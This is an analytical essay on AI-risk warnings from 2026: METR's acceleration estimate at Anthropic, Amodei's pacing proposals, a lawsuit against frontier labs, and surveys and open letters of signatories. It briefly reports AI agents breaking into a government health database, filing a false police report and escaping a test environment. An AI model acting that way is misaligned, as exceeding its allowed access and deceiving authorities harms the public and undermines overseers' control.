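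Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's call to slow down.

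The contrast is embarrassing for Anthropic, but the faster period began almost a year before the essay, so the estimate can't show whether the company slowed down afterwards. Altman had described pacing as progress "slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody outside a company can observe how fast it would otherwise have gone, so it is almost impossible to show that a company has broken such a promise.

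In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These go well beyond publishing safety plans, and they would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals. At least one company is now asking for more than the white papers and workshops that Calo forecast, though Congress has so far passed none of it.

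### Gains and costs

A speed limit could still suit Anthropic. Karpf notes that the company was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and a limit on everyone makes it harder for those behind to catch up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so competitors in any industry would value permission to do so. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

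Warnings can also promote a company as a responsible supplier, rather than promote its product as all-powerful. Amodei openly hopes that AI companies will compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but takes "a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Altman did delay, so OpenAI gave up more to back its warning, although it may have had other reasons to wait for a calmer market.

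Karpf's most practical objection is that evaluators who work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation lack the power of resident bank supervisors. Banks accept those supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also reports seeing entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn far less will eventually apply for those jobs, he argues, and the money to match the salaries would have to come from people invested in Anthropic's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which failed to stop the company's fraud.

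METR's experience at Anthropic lends some support to this objection. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could speed up other AI developers. That reason is consistent with both fear of a dangerous race and a desire to protect trade secrets.

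The warnings have also created a legal risk for the companies. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs, who include the consumer group Public Citizen, are suing under California's law against unfair business practices.

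Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with what AI agents have already done, including getting into an Australian government health database and filing a false report with the Philadelphia police. It then uses the AI leaders' own words against their companies, quoting Altman's 2015 remarks, Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs comment that, unfortunately, the defendants "are not wrong".

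They also quote Anthropic's share prospectus, amended that week, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Companies must tell investors about serious risks, and doing so protects them if investors later sue, so the warning is partly legal routine. Still, it would be odd for a company that used danger purely as a sales pitch to publish it.

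A court may reject the suit, and people who warned years ago could hardly have foreseen it, so it is weak evidence of their motives. But it is good evidence against the idea that extinction warnings reliably move blame onto a future machine, because the plaintiffs use the warnings to argue that the companies knew about the danger and carried on. Staying quiet was not much protection either, since Meta is a defendant although Zuckerberg opposed the slowdown. The complaint quotes his much milder remark that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns".

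### Interest, evidence and belief

A person's interest in a conclusion should affect how much weight others give their word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and hears a warning from an executive who gains from alarm. If the executive would give that warning with a probability of 90% if the danger were serious and 60% if it were not, it should raise the reader's estimate slightly, to about 14%, rather than lower it. The same warning from a witness with nothing to gain, who would give it with a probability of 90% if the danger were serious but only 10% if it were not, should raise the estimate to 50%.

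When a warning serves the person who gives it, readers have reason to discount that person's word, but not arguments that others can check. Amodei's argument from the Hugging Face attack can be checked, because investigators can establish for themselves what the agents did. His estimate that a swarm could take over the internet within a year depends much more on his judgement, so readers have more reason to discount it.

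People who dismiss the danger have financial interests too. Huang sells AI chips, Zuckerberg builds models and Sacks invests in technology companies. Disqualifying everyone with a financial interest would exclude most of the prominent speakers on both sides.

So it makes sense to ask people with less at stake, as *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) does. Scott Alexander, a blogger, helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid and dangerous progress, so he is not neutral himself. His best evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer, and researchers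 who build AI models are not necessarily good at forecasting their effects on society. But a plan to raise the companies' share prices would not explain the answers.

Alexander also points to people who gave up money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei's fear also predates his company. In October 2013, before he had a job in the technology industry, he took part in a long discussion about how to prevent superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. Alexander concludes that the hype, distraction and capture stories are all "clearly false".

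His evidence against a plot is convincing, but several of the best critics do not allege one. Calo wrote that he thought most of the signatories he was criticising were genuinely concerned. Karpf says of Amodei, "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying." They argue that people can sincerely hold a belief that profits them, and a rule can favour Anthropic even if Amodei proposed it in good faith. The sensible response is to judge each proposal by whom it would bind and who would enforce it. Holding AI companies liable for harm their products cause, for example, would not require anyone to settle what Amodei really thinks, and Karpf cites the view of Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already do much more of this.

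Interests can also shape beliefs. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". The 2013 discussion is a good answer to this for Amodei's fear of AI, because he had no company to promote at the time, but not for his belief that a careful company should build the technology anyway because authoritarian governments might otherwise get it first. A September article in Current Affairs took the opposite view in its title, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Amodei may be right, but his business depends on this belief, and a researcher who shares his fear of extinction does not necessarily agree with it.

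## Why people sign, and attempts to widen the list of signatories

Amodei's business interests cannot explain why thousands of people who do not run AI companies have also signed risk statements. Critics have often treated these signatories as a single group that fears extinction and cares little about present harms. In spring 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some of them about their views.

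### Why 37 people signed the pause letter

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper for a computer science course, examines why early signatories signed the Future of Life Institute's letter that March. The students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find and nearly all the early ones with links to MIT. Of the 143 people they emailed, 37 contributed, 21 in interviews and the rest in writing. The group included retired academics, law professors and heads of companies. The most useful questions were open ones, such as what had made people sign, what they wanted the letter to achieve and what made them nervous about AI.

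Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a research company, did not believe anyone who signed had expected one. Some disagreed with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

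The signatories wanted attention, but from different audiences. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield hoped to reach regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference," he said. "Regulators will." Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would help companies justify being cautious while their competitors rushed. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

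Struckman and Kupiec do not say how many of the 37 feared extinction. They report that a large majority did not envisage the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter and that "a few" shared its focus on existential risk. They did not ask about extinction directly in their written questions, so they may not have been able to count. One of the few was James Koppel, a software researcher, who thought that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

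Most of the interviewees worried about lost jobs. Others mentioned propaganda, fraud, people who grow attached to chatbots, and the power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the low pay of content moderators in poorer countries and their lack of psychological support. Gebru and her co-authors had criticised the letter for leaving out exploited workers, and Winfield, a signatory, shared their concern about the workers. The paper hardly mentions biased decisions about loans or policing.

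These interviews are weak evidence about signatories in general. About a quarter of the people the students contacted took part, and those with doubts about the letter may have been the most eager to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in April and May, after weeks of public criticism, which gave people a reason to distance themselves from the parts that critics had mocked. The students also let interviewees approve how the paper represented them. Still, a few clear cases are enough to show that people could sign the letter without fearing extinction or ignoring data workers.

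The same cases support the critics on a different point, that a small group of drafters chose the subject and people with other priorities supplied much of the credibility that got it attention. The Future of Life Institute says its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when someone asked them to sign. Vardi's reputation therefore added weight to sentences he rejected.

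### What signatories say to the critics

The institute accepted such disagreement, writing that "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK." To show that it took present harms seriously, it pointed to policies it had supported, including the European Union's AI Act, a European proposal on liability for AI, and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. Its support for these policies is better evidence than an expression of concern, since they were useful even to people who had never heard of the letter. But the institute did not explain why the letter had left out data workers. On who should decide, it said only that all concerned stakeholders should be able to contribute.

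It also answered the charge of hype by saying that it assumed machines could match the best people at almost any task, and sooner than many expected. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," it added. Progress since then has fit that assumption much better than it has fit the views of the critics who rejected it.

The Center for AI Safety gave a different reason for its one-sentence statement. It said it wanted to help people who found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. Concern is common knowledge when each expert is worried, knows that the others are, and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet as long as colleagues seem unconcerned, and a public list of names can encourage that researcher to speak. This is a good reason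 to publish a list, but accepting it means conceding the critics' point about standing, because a list of unknown people would have reassured the researcher much less.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, and Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, DAIR, disagreed over whether the statement was a distraction. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Baker called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. He told PBS there was no reason society could not manage "urgent, ongoing harms" while starting to address future ones. He is right that a society can do both, but Baker was objecting to the Center's choice to put its famous signatories behind a sentence about future harms alone.

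Bengio has come closer to the critics on who should decide. He said that scientists must work out how to design systems that are incapable of harming people, and that the public needs "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future", in a statement quoted by Nolan (2025) in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*. The critics had made a similar request in 2023, asking for immigrants, artists and gig workers to have a part in the decisions. Bengio did not explain how the public would get its say, and he did not address existing bias.

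### What a short statement hides

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the Center for AI Safety's statement and was surprised when the New York Times and the BBC reported that experts or industry leaders were warning of extinction. Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, as a danger "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He agreed with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who had criticised the statement, that more urgent harms deserved more weight, and concluded that he should also "learn not to sign on to group statements".

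It would be unfair to blame the reporters for this. "Extinction" is the fifth word of the sentence, and Schneier admitted that he should have paid it more attention. But reporters could not have learned from the rest of the sentence that he had signed because of the comparison with pandemics. The text contained no reasons, so journalists had to supply one, and they based it on the most alarming word.

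Organisers keep statements short because each extra claim reduces the number of people willing to sign. If 90% of experts accept any given claim about AI, and they judge each claim independently, then 90% agree with a statement that makes one claim, but only about 35% agree with everything in a statement that makes ten. A commenter on the forum post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics* wrote that saying little was "essential" for such an impressive list, and also mentioned Schneier's near-retraction.

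An AI professor wrote in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that the wording was bound to create alarm and should have been more specific. With more detail, readers would have known what the signatories wanted, but they might still not have known why each of them signed, since the pause letter was much longer and Vardi signed it anyway. A better solution is to ask signatories for a sentence or two of their own, as some later organisers did.

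### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by a much more varied group. They called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This time the organisers gave some reasons in an introduction, which lists fears about economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security before "potential human extinction".

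Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, along with Prince Harry and Meghan, the musician will.i.am, Richard Branson, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, who was America's top military officer under Presidents Bush and Obama. The list had more than 1,000 names at release and later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

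The new signatories were more varied in politics and profession. It is hard to argue that Bannon and the Duchess of Sussex signed to protect the same interest, or that either wanted to promote a language model. But the best-known of them had even more social capital than the professors. A prince can get a warning into newspapers that would ignore a computer scientist, and the critics had been objecting to much the same kind of influence.

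The demand for public buy-in was a more substantial change. It appears to give ordinary people a veto, although the statement does not say whether a vote, a law or an opinion poll would count. The institute published a poll of American adults with the statement. According to Nolan's report, a clear majority of 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, interpreted the last figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because people who do not support the status quo may be undecided about it.

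### The staff letter of July 2026

The next large statement came from employees of several AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On 4 June, Anthropic had become the first leading company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

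The signatories asked for help in building tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported this accurately in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day. It has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The Anthropic signatories include Jacob Coxon, whose resignation posts came six weeks later. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). By one tally, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

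Signing was safest at the companies whose leaders agreed with the letter. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Employees who signed there were agreeing with their bosses, which is far easier than what Gebru did at Google in 2020. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Zvi Mowshowitz, who welcomed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, remarked that staff from Elon Musk's AI company were conspicuously missing. They may have disagreed with it or thought it unwise to sign.

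Seventy of the first-day signatories added comments, which gave many different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support conflicted because he firmly opposes regulatory capture. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation to address risks to labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment as well as to safety.

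Laura Weidinger of Google, whose earlier research catalogued the social harms of language models, including discrimination, also signed. She wrote that a "mindless race" gets in the way of introducing AI deliberately and in the public interest. Her argument answers the distraction hypothesis better than a promise to care about everything, because a company in less of a hurry also has more time to look for bias. However, the letter concerns automated AI research at a few companies, not the systems that other organisations already use.

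The letter is vague about how bad things could get. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "emerging risks" could refer either to the summer's hacking or to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatories. People who feared extinction signed the letter even though it never used the word, just as Schneier had signed a sentence about extinction in 2023 without expecting it.

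### Joint declarations with unions, churches and civil rights groups

Lists of celebrities and of AI employees leave out organisations that represent large numbers of ordinary people. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which many such organisations had endorsed. Members of the coalition wrote it in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and several Christian organisations. The Verge Today (2026) reported that AI thought leaders had issued the invitations to New Orleans, so the AI safety community was still the host.

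The coalition agreed on 33 principles in a declaration that doesn't mention extinction. One principle would prohibit superintelligence on roughly the same terms as the October statement, but most concern more immediate dangers, including chatbots that exploit children, AI monopolies, invasions of privacy and companies that escape liability for harm. Another forbids AI companies "undue influence over rules that govern them", which reflects the critics' complaint about regulatory capture.

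Meredith Whittaker, who in 2023 had dismissed Hinton's scenarios as largely made up, endorsed the declaration alongside Bengio. So did Vardi, who had disagreed with nearly every line of the pause letter. Their endorsements suggest that a text about power and accountability can attract people who are put off by one about extinction. But none of the declaration's 33 principles deals with discrimination or with the people who label data.

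Labour groups led a second joint text that spring. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with workers' interests, organised a letter to Congress with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. The signatories warned that employers' use of AI could expose workers to discrimination, violate their privacy and threaten their livelihoods, and asked for federal rules that states could strengthen. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the National Action Network signed, as did Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaign on the dangers of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter went to Congress, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

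| Text | Main signatories | Names extinction | Names harm to jobs or workers | Names discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, celebrities, politicians, members of the public | In the introduction only | In the introduction only | No |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Unions, churches, AI safety groups, campaigners | No | Yes | No |
| Letter on workers, spring 2026 | Unions, civil rights groups, a few AI safety groups | No | Yes | Yes |
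| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Staff of AI companies | No | No | No |

Discrimination appears only in the text that labour groups organised. Three of that text's signatories, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen, also backed the September letter to Senate leaders, which left out biased decisions. Signing another group's text takes little effort, so a coalition is better judged by whether its members still include one another's concerns when they write their own demands.

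### The case for a movement of ordinary people

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, argues for going much further than joint letters. "Normies" are people outside the small world where AI safety developed. The article argues that for years the field relied on closed-door meetings between researchers, executives and policymakers, partly from fear that publicity would start a race. Lobbyists and populist politicians filled the space it left. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew a couple of hundred people at most, nearly all white and most of them men.

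The proposed way to broaden support is to start with what already worries people, such as their jobs, their children and data centres near schools. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that concern about extinction cannot overcome the industry's money unless it is "allied to constituencies who can lend their power". He blames both job losses and surveillance on a small group of billionaires who answer to nobody.

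Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees. He fears that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will end up dropping the risk of extinction, and he argues that popular demands, such as a ban on new data centres, do not always make good policy. In his view, the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run popular campaign could damage both. McCoy replies that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that whoever has organised voters will shape it.

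Leicht fears the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, that present harms will draw attention away from extinction. The declaration partly supports him because it omits the word "extinction", but it keeps the ban on superintelligence. This suggests that a coalition can drop the frightening argument for a policy and still keep the policy.

Critics of extinction warnings have a different reason to be wary. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, told Transformer that extinction was his main concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". People who have lost their jobs may not like their cause being used as a means to another goal, and campaigners who use it that way may drop it once they have the law they wanted.

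Transformer accepts that the people most directly affected by AI are the least represented in the AI safety community. Its examples are graduates who cannot find work, women humiliated by fake sexual images, and content moderators in Nairobi. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains video creators to talk about AI safety, asked how people who had never consulted him could know what he needed. His question also applies to the princes and laureates who signed in October 2025 and the engineers who signed in July 2026.

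The unions come closer, because their members can vote out leaders who neglect them. Communications Workers of America, which has published American data workers' complaints about pay and conditions, signed the spring letter to Congress. But the letter is about employers who use AI on their staff and does not mention the people who label the data. Kenya's Data Labelers Association neither signed the letter nor endorsed the declaration.
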